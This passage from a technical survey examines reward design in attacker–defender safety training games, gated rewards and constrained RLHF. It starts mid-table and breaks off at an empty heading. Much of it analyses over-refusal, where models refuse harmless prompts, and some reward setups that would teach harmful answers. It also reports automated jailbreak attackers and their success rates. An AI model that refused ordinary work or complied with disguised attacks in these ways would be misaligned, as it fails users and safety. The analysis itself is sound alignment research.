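| Self-RedTeam, Qwen | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Self-RedTeam, Llama | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| AdvGame, Qwen | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100.0% → 94.4% | 82.4% → 81.2% |
| AdvGame, Llama | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% | 84.4% → 88.0% |
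| MAGIC, Qwen | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% |
| MAGIC, Llama | 65.9% → 14.7% | 99.2% → 96.8% | 90.8% → 93.2% |

The teams used different judges and disagree about how well Self-RedTeam performs, so the before-and-after change within a row is more reliable than a comparison between rows. None of the six models began refusing everything. Compliance on XSTest's plainly worded questions rose for five models and fell by 1.2 points for the sixth. Compliance on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks fell for all six, though only AdvGame's Llama lost more than six points.

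Self-RedTeam's hardest case was a Llama model whose safety training other developers had removed. Its attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, but its compliance on jailbreak-style harmless prompts also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%. A model that has to learn refusal from scratch through the game seems to learn to refuse too often.

The safety gains partly persist against attacks that adapt to the trained model. AdvGame cut the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites its prompts, from 45.0% to 7.2% against Qwen on HarmBench, and MAGIC cut it from 44.4% to 25.3%. AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger automated attack, still succeeded against the MAGIC-trained Qwen on 54.7% of the harmful requests, down from 75.0%.

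AdvGame also produces a useful attacker. Given ten attempts per request, it jailbroke the original Qwen model on 55.6% of HarmBench's harmful requests, more often than PAIR did. It jailbroke the trained defender on 11.3%.

### The refusal threshold under these rewards

The refusal rule predicts when a defender that is unsure about a prompt should refuse. With Self-RedTeam's reward, answering a harmful prompt loses *a* = 2*r*_harm + 2*r*_refusal relative to refusing it, and refusing a harmless prompt loses *b* = 2*r*_refusal relative to answering it. The best policy therefore refuses when the probability of harm exceeds

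*b*/(*a* + *b*) = *r*_refusal/(*r*_harm + 2*r*_refusal).

If *r*_refusal and *r*_harm are equal, the threshold is 1/3, so a defender should refuse a prompt even when it thinks the prompt is 60% likely to be harmless. Raising *r*_refusal helps only up to a point, because the threshold stays below 1/2 for any positive *r*_harm.

That matters because the attacker is trained to make harmless and harmful prompts look alike. If it succeeded completely, every rewritten prompt would have a 0.5 probability of being harmful, since half of the seeds are. The defender would then do best by answering only the plain prompts, because in the example it would average 1 for refusing all the rewritten prompts and 0 for answering them all. The faithfulness reward makes complete success unlikely, because the judge must still be able to tell harmless and harmful prompts apart. But the defender may be worse at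 this than the judge, and the game can then reward the partial collapse it is meant to prevent. One remedy would be to use more harmless seeds. With a threshold of 1/3, they would have to make up more than two thirds of the rewritten prompts.

MAGIC's reward sizes give an even lower threshold of 1/4, but its learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), largely cancels this. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two of four responses refuse and the other two answer fully. On a harmful prompt, each refusal earns 1.5 and each answer −1.5. On a harmless prompt, each refusal earns 0.5 and each answer 1.5. After rescaling, the better responses get +1 and the worse ones −1 on both prompts. As long as every response is either a refusal or a full answer, answering a harmful prompt and refusing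 a harmless one therefore count equally, and the effective threshold is about 1/2. Self-RedTeam instead rescales rewards across the whole batch, which preserves their relative sizes.

AdvGame's threshold should also be about 1/2 if its judge is equally decisive about both kinds of seed, so the threshold does not explain why AdvGame's Llama lost 29 points of compliance on jailbreak-style prompts. The cause may be how strongly DPO amplifies small preferences. In AdvGame's derivation, if refusing beats answering in a share *w* of comparisons, the ideal defender's odds of refusing are the original model's odds multiplied by (*w*/(1 − *w*))^(1/β), where β is the weight on drift. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1, so if refusing wins 60% of comparisons, the odds of refusing become about 58 times as high, though real training may stop well short of that.

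These thresholds assume that the defender must either refuse or answer in full. It can also give a vague reply that is neither harmful nor a refusal. Take a prompt with a 0.3 probability of being harmful and the Self-RedTeam column of the first table:

- refusing earns 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average
- answering in full earns 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8
- a vague reply earns 0.7 × 2 = 1.4

A vague reply never scores worse than a full answer, because the reward does not measure answer quality. This is probably one reason Liu and colleagues needed an extra supervised loss to preserve conversation quality. It also means that a high compliance rate does not guarantee useful answers.

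### An equilibrium in which the defender always refuses

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem: at an equilibrium of the game, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The theorem uses a simpler reward than the one in training. An unsafe response scores −1, a safe one scores between 0 and 1, and a refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The proof runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
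2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's payoff is −1.
3. By refusing everything, the defender would get 0. It would gain by switching, so the starting point was not an equilibrium.

Wen and colleagues point out that if the defender varies its answers, this guarantees safety only on average. A defender that gives an unsafe response worth −1 10% of the time and a useful one worth 0.5 the rest of the time still has a positive average of 0.35. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to each prompt separately. The defender would then drop the unsafe response, because that raises its average to 0.5. Their theorem therefore guarantees that every response is safe, but it too assumes that a refusal or other safe fallback is always available.

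La Malfa and colleagues show that always refusing can be an equilibrium. If the defender always refuses, its payoff is 0 whatever the attacker sends, so the attacker cannot gain by changing its prompts. The defender cannot gain by answering either, as long as the attacker sends only prompts where answering has an expected payoff of 0 or less. For example, suppose an answer has a 0.6 chance of being helpful, which earns 0.5, and a 0.4 chance of being unsafe, which earns −1. The expected payoff of answering is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so refusing is better.

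The same game has another equilibrium with an ideal defender, which refuses only what it should and answers everything else well. This defender's payoff is also 0, because the attacker then sends only malicious prompts, on which the best possible score is 0. The two defenders differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker has no reason to send. Converging to an equilibrium therefore guarantees that the defender is safe, but not that it is useful.

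The problem is worse when the game contains no harmless prompts. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that in a purely malicious game with a sequence of interactions, always refusing achieves the best possible payoff. It proposes maximising worst-case helpfulness on harmless interactions, subject to zero safety failures. The problem also arises in practice in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), where a judge scores responses from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a prohibited request) and the attacker earns (score − 1)/4. The defender earns the complement, so if that were its only reward, it could do no better than refuse everything.

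### How far harmless seeds solve the problem

Self-RedTeam's training reward differs from the theorem's in ways that rule out total refusal. The attacker cannot send only malicious prompts, since it must rewrite whichever seed it receives and loses reward for changing the seed's class. A refusal also no longer earns the same reward on every prompt. With half of the prompts harmless, a defender that always refuses averages *r*_harm, while one that judges every prompt correctly averages *r*_harm + *r*_refusal. As long as the defender can recognise some harmless prompts, it gains by answering them.

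But changing the reward also removes a premise of the safety theorem. Liu and colleagues address this in an appendix by treating the extra terms as constraints on the players. The attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They conclude that the theorem then applies unchanged. However, the proof as written does not carry over, because its third step has the defender switch to refusing everything, which the constraint forbids.

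The proof can be repaired by switching the defender to a policy that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. Such a policy exists in theory because each prompt has a label, and training is meant to test whether a real model can learn it. According to the appendix, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one, and finite penalties enforce the constraints only approximately.

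AdvGame's equilibrium has a similar gap. Paulus and colleagues show that the penalty on drift from the original models makes the equilibrium unique, so a useless defender and an ideal one cannot both be stable. But their argument assumes the defender knows the seed and whether it is harmful, in which case it would have no reason to refuse a harmless prompt. The real defender sees only the rewritten prompt and, as they note, has to infer the rest.

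The evidence for harmless seeds is therefore mainly empirical. All three games avoided total collapse, as expected from their incentives, but in all three the trained models complied somewhat less often with the jailbreak-style harmless prompts that the attackers were rewarded for imitating.

### Cooperative designs

WaltzRL, from *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), trains two agents together as collaborators rather than opponents. A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent comments on its answers using a summary of safety guidelines. The conversation agent learns to adopt useful suggestions while still responding only to the user's original request.

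The training data contains 10,000 adversarial attack prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 borderline harmless prompts from OR-Bench, excluding any in OR-Bench's hard test subset. Good feedback therefore has to correct needless refusals as well as unsafe answers. Neither agent benefits from provoking a failure, so neither has a reason to seek gibberish. Because the prompts are fixed, however, training does not search for new cues that the defender has started to overreact to.

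SEAR, the method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, puts the attacker and defender roles into a single chain of thought. On a harmful prompt, the model earns one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. The rationale is that current models often decide to refuse before considering what a prompt might mean. A model that has practised following an unsafe interpretation and then backing out should be better at noticing when a harmless interpretation exists.

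Both rewards are computed from the scores of OpenAI's moderation classifier. The reasoning reward is the highest harm score for the reasoning, capped at 0.3 so that the model is not rewarded for ever more extreme reasoning. The answer reward is 1 minus the highest harm score for the answer. For example, reasoning that scores 0.6 gets a reward of 0.3, and a refusal that scores 0.01 gets 0.99.

The researchers needed three attempts to make this work:

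1. Adding the two rewards and applying the sum to the whole output made the reasoning steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful.
2. Training only on outputs whose answers were not yet fully safe had the opposite effect, and the harmful reasoning faded.
3. Applying each reward only to its own part of the text produced harmful exploration followed by safe answers.

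SEAR does not reward its reasoning for provoking false refusals. It rewards harmful exploration only on harmful prompts. To prevent blanket refusal, it uses the usual method of mixing in harmless prompts with a separate helpfulness reward.

SEAR's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, against 0.892 for the same model trained only on the safety of its final answers. The version from the first attempt scored 0.910. The gains are small, and the measure is a poor test of balance between the two. It is the quadratic mean √((*s*² + *c*²)/2), where *s* is the share of attacks the model withstands and *c* is compliance, and it favours uneven results. A model with *s* = 1.0 and *c* = 0.8 scores 0.906, slightly more than one with 0.9 on both, and a model that refuses everything would still score 0.71.

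SEAR's results are clearer for attacks that plant harmful text at the start of the model's reasoning. Under these attacks, its answers to ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 after training on final answers alone and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size.

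## Separate helpfulness and safety rewards, and the gate between them

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC give the defender separate rewards for avoiding harm and for refusing correctly. The second reward is only as accurate as the gate, the rule that decides which prompts deserve a refusal. Gates predate these games and come from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer and the chat model then trains to score well on it.

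### The case against a single score

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic encountered the problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses in ordinary conversations and the more harmful one in conversations meant to provoke the model. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, because a model that gives high scores to detailed, obliging answers ranks the more harmful response above the less harmful one.

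Training on both kinds of data largely fixed the reward model, and larger models coped better with the mixture, which is the best argument for keeping one score. But some of the chat models trained on the mixed score became too cautious, recommending professional help to users who expressed almost any unhappiness. The researchers noted that harmlessness is easy to learn because a stock refusal is enough, while helpfulness takes skill. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Anthropic researchers, added that the earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. It attributed this to the crowdworkers' ratings, which had rewarded evasiveness.

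With a single score, a flat refusal and a detailed harmful answer can get the same middling number, so the developer can't tell from the score what went wrong. The mix of training data also determines how much helpfulness offsets a given amount of harm, without anyone choosing that tradeoff. Separate scores let annotators judge helpfulness and safety one at a time, and let the developer retrain either scorer alone.

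Adding the helpfulness and safety scores with fixed weights is not enough, because the safety scorer's mistakes can then affect the reward on any prompt. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, and the safety scorer gives 0.2 to a correct answer about killing a Python process because of the wording. The answer gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 and a flat refusal gets 0.6, so training favours the refusal. If a gate scores this prompt on helpfulness alone, the answer gets 1 and the refusal gets 0.

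### Llama 2's gate

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. If *H* and *S* are their scores for response *y* to prompt *x*, both between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

*R*(*y* | *x*) = *S*(*y* | *x*) if *x* is tagged as safety-related or *S*(*y* | *x*) < 0.15

*R*(*y* | *x*) = *H*(*y* | *x*) otherwise

The tags mark prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. The threshold is a backup for prompts without a tag. The team then rescaled the result and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model.

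The table applies the rule to a harmful request that is disguised well enough to escape the tag. The scores are invented.

| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, recognised as unsafe | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Plain refusal | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safe, general answer | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Harmful answer, not recognised as unsafe | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

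The last row shows a serious weakness. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would get the helpfulness score, which can be high for a detailed harmful answer.

On tagged prompts, by contrast, only the safety score counts, so the plain refusal (0.95) beats the safe, general answer (0.8). In the refusal rule, this puts the penalty for a false refusal, *b*, close to zero, unless the safety model has learned to prefer useful answers among safe ones. The gate therefore prevents blanket refusal on ordinary prompts, but not on harmless prompts that look harmful enough to be tagged. Llama 2's 38% refusal rate on XSTest fits this account, although the model's system prompt and other safety training probably contributed.

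### Rule-based rewards

In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues replace the safety reward model with written rules. Each safety prompt calls for one of three kinds of response: a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for users who mention self-harm, for example) or full compliance. A language model then grades a response on simple true-or-false statements, such as whether it apologises, refuses or judges the user. The reward is

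*R* = *R*_helpful + Σ *w*ᵢ φᵢ

where *R*_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is mostly the grader's probability that statement *i* is true, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. A small set of ranked example responses determines the weights. For each pair in which response A should beat response B, the fitting procedure minimises max(0, 1 + *R*(B) − *R*(A)). If the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a good refusal 0.2, for instance, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 2.8 before that pair stops contributing to the loss.

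This design rewards refusal on some prompts and penalizes it on others. A needless refusal lowers both the rule-based score and the helpfulness score, whereas Llama 2's gate does not guarantee a penalty for needlessly refusing a tagged prompt. Mu and colleagues combined the share of prompts without unsafe responses and the share without over-refusal into one F1 score. Their method scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a baseline trained on human safety feedback.

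The rules still depend on knowing which kind of response a prompt calls for. If a disguised harmful request is labeled "comply", the rules reward answering it. Developers can check these labels in advance when they train on a fixed set of prompts, but not when an attacker writes new prompts at every step.

### When the judge mislabels a disguised prompt

Self-RedTeam's judge labels the rewritten prompt, so a good enough disguise can lead it to label a harmful request harmless. The defender's reward for each response is then:

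- for a harmful answer, −*r*_harm for the harm and +*r*_refusal for not refusing a "harmless" prompt, which makes *r*_refusal − *r*_harm
- for a refusal, +*r*_harm for a harmless response and −*r*_refusal for refusing, which makes *r*_harm − *r*_refusal

| *r*_harm | *r*_refusal | Harmful answer | Refusal | What training teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No preference |
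| 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 | Give the harmful answer |

A developer who sees the defender refusing too much would naturally raise *r*_refusal, and so could end up paying for successful jailbreaks.

Occasional mislabelling does less damage because the correctly labelled prompts outweigh it. If both rewards are 1, refusing normally scores 4 points more than a harmful answer. When the judge mislabels a share *m* of the disguised harmful prompts, the average advantage shrinks to 4(1 − *m*). If it mislabels half of them, the defender should refuse only when the probability of harm exceeds one half, instead of one third.

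The attacker's reward for keeping the seed's label also discourages such disguises, because it becomes an equal penalty when the judge assigns a different label. If that reward is also 1, a jailbreak that the judge labels harmful earns the attacker 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A jailbreak that the judge mislabels as harmless earns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, the same as a correctly labelled attack that the defender refuses. The attacker's instructions also require a rewritten harmful prompt to remain detectable by the safety classifier.

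This incentive keeps most of the training labels correct, but it steers the attacker away from disguises that fool the judge, which are the ones the defender most needs to train on. The incentive can also fail. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of its rewrites that kept the seed's label fell to about 60%. That figure does not separate disguises that fooled the judge from rewrites that changed the meaning.

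The measured gain from a better judge is small. Liu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard, a newer safety classifier, in place of WildGuard. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%, while compliance on XSTest fell from 96.0% to 94.9%. The two classifiers may miss many of the same disguises.

#### Checking the response

Self-RedTeam checks the response for harm, but the refusal reward can cancel the result of that check. One fix is to give any harmful response the refusal penalty instead of the reward for not refusing. On a mislabelled prompt, the harmful answer then gets −*r*_harm − *r*_refusal and the refusal still gets *r*_harm − *r*_refusal, so the refusal scores higher by 2*r*_harm however large *r*_refusal is. Llama 2's threshold works on the same principle, since a recognisably unsafe response cannot receive the helpfulness score.

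The repair relies on harm being easier to see in the answer than in the request. It usually should be, because a fictional frame can hide the purpose of a question, but an answer that gives usable dangerous instructions has to state them. An attacker can weaken the check by asking for an answer that is encoded or spread over several turns.

A vague but safe reply earns the maximum reward on any prompt labelled harmless, including a mislabelled one, so refusal is not the best response even there.

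### When the gate uses the seed's label

MAGIC takes each prompt's label from its seed, which avoids the judge's mistakes about prompts. A prompt built from a harmful seed still counts as harmful for the refusal reward, however innocent the attacker makes it look. Qwen3Guard judges the response, and Wen and colleagues count answers it labels "controversial" as harmful.

But the label can become wrong if the attacker changes the prompt's meaning. Suppose the seed prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and the attacker turns it into a question about how locks work. With MAGIC's rewards of 1 for harm and 0.5 for refusal, a good, harmless answer gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a refusal gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Training then teaches the defender to refuse a harmless question, and the group-based rescaling in MAGIC's learning algorithm can make that training signal as strong as it is for a real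 attack.

MAGIC's reward gives the attacker an incentive to write such prompts. The attacker's instructions require it to keep the seed's topic and harmfulness, but its reward contains only the negative of the defender's reward and a term for correct formatting. The attacker gets −1.5 when the defender refuses a harmful request, and −0.5 when the attacker softens the request until the defender answers harmlessly. An attacker that cannot elicit a harmful answer can therefore improve its score by softening the request. On harmless seeds, it also gains by making the request harmful, since a harmful answer earns it +0.5 and a harmless one −1.5.

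It is unclear how often this happened in practice. MAGIC's largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, lost more compliance than the two smaller ones, falling from 100% to 94.4% on WildJailbreak's jailbreak-style harmless prompts and from 93.6% to 88.8% on XSTest. The larger drop could come from softened prompts or from an attacker that wrote more convincing look-alikes.

AdvGame combines the seed's label with a check on the rewrite. Its judge compares the rewritten prompt with the seed and decides whether the rewrite is faithful. This should be easier than judging a disguised prompt on its own, because the judge can see the original request. The defender's two answers are also judged against the seed, so the disguise does not affect that comparison.

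If the rewrite is unfaithful, Paulus and colleagues set each answer's probability of winning to 0.5. With this setting, their loss is lowest when the defender's relative odds of the two answers match the original model's, so the example still pulls the defender slightly back towards its earlier behaviour.

AdvGame's gate creates the soundest incentives of the three. It is also the most demanding, because it needs seeds with known, correct labels, which developers rarely have for prompts from real users. The reported results don't isolate the gate's effect, since the three games also differ in their judges, learning algorithms and number of models. AdvGame's Llama model lost 29 points of compliance on jailbreak-style prompts even though AdvGame's labels were reliable, so a good gate does not prevent over-refusal by itself.

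### Safe completions

Some requests have no correct label because the user's intent is unclear. A question about the wiring and current needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge, for example, could come from a licensed fireworks operator or from someone building a bomb. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to decide between complying and refusing, two versions of this question. It fully answered the technically worded version and refused the slightly more suspicious-sounding one, although both asked for the same information.

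Their alternative grades what the model writes. Training has two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learns from examples that reason through OpenAI's written safety policy and choose a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for response *i* is

*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

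where *s*ᵢ measures how well the response follows the policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for none, and *h*ᵢ measures helpfulness on the same scale. Helpfulness can be direct, when the response does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal.

Invented scores for the pyrotechnics question show the effect on the incentive to refuse:

| Response | *s* | *h* | Reward |
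|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| General answer without operational detail | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The same answer with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

A plain refusal scores higher than a dangerous answer but lower than almost any safe response with some content, so blanket refusal earns little reward on any kind of prompt, including harmful ones. The last row shows the drawback of a smooth reward. The model earns more by breaking the policy slightly whenever the proportional gain in helpfulness outweighs the proportional drop in *s*, so the result depends heavily on how sharply *s* falls for small violations.

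Each prompt's safety category still determines which policy applies, and that policy requires a refusal when the user states an intention to cause harm. But no one has to label in advance whether the user is innocent.

#### Results

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which uses safe completions but differs from o3 in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model graded the responses for safety, then scored the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

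In the controlled comparison, safe completions improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on malicious prompts and slightly on the others. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones.

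People agreed with the automated graders. Between three and five reviewers compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of them posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

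The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is weak evidence about over-refusal. The grading scale gives 1, the lowest score, to a hard refusal, 2 to safety education and 3 to useful alternatives, so a model can gain a point or two by adding these to its refusals without answering any more requests. The small gains on harmless prompts are the relevant evidence, but they are measured as average helpfulness scores, which cannot be converted into a refusal rate. The prompts also came from ordinary use, whereas an attacker that adapts to the model might learn to collect general answers that are individually permissible and combine them.

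*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing, and changes only the content of refusals by adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. This makes false refusals less frustrating for the user but does not reduce how often they happen.

### TriPlay-RL's three levels

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, bring response grading into a game between an attacker and a defender. An evaluator model, which also trains during the game, sorts each of the defender's responses into one of three classes:

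- unsafe, which earns −1
- a plain refusal, which earns 0
- safe and helpful, which earns +1

The reward does not depend on whether the prompt is harmful, so a disguise cannot cause the mislabelling that occurs in Self-RedTeam. The defender receives −1 if it answers a disguised request harmfully.

Under the almost identical reward scale in Self-RedTeam's theorem, always refusing can be an equilibrium. TriPlay-RL avoids this by counting constructive guidance as helpful even when the request is malicious. A defender earns +1 for redirecting the user towards something safe and 0 for refusing, so always refusing is no longer the best policy as long as the defender can find a safe redirection.

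The reward also encourages fairly risky attempts to help. If an attempt turns out unsafe with probability *q* and otherwise succeeds, its expected reward is (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. Trying to help therefore beats refusing whenever *q* is below one half, so a defender that couldn't get *q* below 40% would still try to help. Setting the penalty for unsafe answers to −3 would lower the break-even point to one quarter. In practice, training should also reduce *q*, since a safe, helpful answer always scores best.

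Tan and colleagues wrapped each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench in nine ways to make 1,800 seeds for the attacker. Over ten rounds, the attack success rate against Qwen3-14B fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench. Scores on coding, science and mathematics tests barely changed, and accuracy on an instruction-following test fell by about one point.

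The researchers suggest that the positive reward kept the model useful. The evidence is thin, because the defender trained only on attack prompts and their tests of general ability contain few harmless questions that look dangerous. General ability can stay almost intact even when a model refuses too much, as happened with latent adversarial training, where compliance on XSTest fell sharply. A defender trained only on attacks could learn to answer every suspicious-looking prompt with safety advice, which the evaluator would count as helpful guidance but a user with an innocent question would experience as a refusal.

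The reward scheme also depends on the evaluator telling the three classes apart. On a test set of 3,000 labelled responses, the 14-billion-parameter evaluator was 98.2% accurate, but the 8-billion version was only 64.3% accurate and the 4-billion version 56.2%. All three roles start from the same base model, so the smallest defender was trained with an evaluator that misclassified more than four in ten responses. If such an evaluator mistakes refusals for guidance, the reward for refusing rises from 0 to +1 and the incentive to help disappears.

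## Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

A developer who scores helpfulness and harm separately still has to decide how many points of helpfulness outweigh one point of harm. The scores have no natural scale, so any number is partly a guess, and the best number changes as the model learns. Early in training, a model may give harmful answers to half of the dangerous requests it receives, so harm needs a heavy weight. Once those answers have stopped, the same weight keeps rewarding the model for becoming safer, and the easiest way to do that is to refuse more.

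Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit on harm and uses a Lagrange multiplier to adjust the weight on the harm penalty during training, instead of keeping that weight fixed. Once the model is within the limit, the multiplier falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness. If this works, the model stops becoming more cautious before it reaches blanket refusal.

### How Safe RLHF works

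In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Separating the two questions increased agreement among the crowdworkers to 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, from 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

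The reward model *R* is trained on the helpfulness rankings. For each pair, training minimises −log σ(*R*(better) − *R*(worse)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) turns a score difference into a probability.

The cost model *C* learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. If *y*₁ is the more harmful response of a pair and *y*₂ the less harmful one, its loss is

−log σ(*C*(*y*₁) − *C*(*y*₂)) − log σ(*s*₁*C*(*y*₁)) − log σ(*s*₂*C*(*y*₂))

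where the sign *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term puts the two responses in order. The other terms push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, which makes zero the boundary between them. A harmless response with a cost of −2 adds only 0.13 to the loss through its sign term, while one with a cost of +2 adds 2.13. Without the sign terms, adding 100 to every cost would change nothing, and a limit of zero would have no meaning.

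Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise *J*_R(θ) subject to *J*_C(θ) ≤ 0

where *J*_R is the average reward and *J*_C is the average cost plus a constant *d*. Raising *d* makes the limit stricter. They used 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the later rounds, which required an average cost of −3 or lower. The Lagrangian turns the constrained problem into a contest between the model's weights θ and the multiplier λ:

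min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −*J*_R(θ) + λ*J*_C(θ)

Training alternates between the two. The model takes a step towards a higher *R* − λ*C*, divided by 1 + λ to keep the step size steady. Then the multiplier changes according to a moving average of recent costs:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ*J*_C(θ)

With λ at 1 and the learning rate α at 0.04, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to about 1.08, and one 2 points below lowers it to about 0.92. The update also scales with λ, so a small multiplier changes slowly. At λ = 0.1, the same 2-point violation raises it by less than 1%, which could be too slow if attacks improve suddenly.

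Besides the multiplier, the method protects helpfulness with a retain loss on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, weighted 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each round they sampled responses from the current model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also preferred the final model, by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 points for harmlessness on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

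The team adjusted the prompts before each round. The first round's safety prompts came mostly from public datasets, and the model soon handled most of them safely. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model by hand and added the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Some of these prompts asked the model to play a bigot or to explain the advantages of something harmful, and others dictated the opening words of the answer. Each round's mix combined these attacks with ordinary prompts, safety prompts that the model already handled and ones that it still failed. This was a slow form of adversarial training in which people wrote a new batch of attacks each round.

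To test the argument against fixed weights, Dai and colleagues trained models on *R* − ν*C* with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Training put too little emphasis on safety when the weight was 0.5 or less, and too little on helpfulness when it was 5 or more. In GPT-4's comparisons, even the models trained with moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved on Alpaca less than the Safe RLHF model did.

That result supports adjusting the weight during training, but it does not show that a fixed weight must perform worse. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the constrained problem has the same best value as its Lagrangian form when the model can represent any policy. A developer who knew the multiplier's value at the solution in advance could use it as a fixed weight and reach the same ideal policy. The main advantage of adjusting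 the multiplier during training is that it finds this value without a search, and a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have closed some of the gap.

Dai and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Their test prompts covered the 14 harm categories, public datasets and the red-team attacks, and they report no refusal rate on harmless requests. Evaluators' preference for the final model's answers is weak evidence against over-refusal, because evaluators can prefer a polite, well-explained refusal to a clumsy answer. In one of the team's examples, the second-round model listed some advantages of restricting access to education when asked, and the third-round model refused. The team present the refusal as an improvement, although a student preparing for a debate might reasonably ask the same question.

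Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) later tested a Safe RLHF model on XSTest in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Human reviewers judged that it correctly answered 221 of the 250 harmless prompts (88%) and correctly refused 179 of the 200 harmful ones. Safe RLHF therefore seems to have avoided blanket refusal, but we can't tell how much compliance the model lost without a score for the original Alpaca model.

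### The multiplier and the refusal threshold

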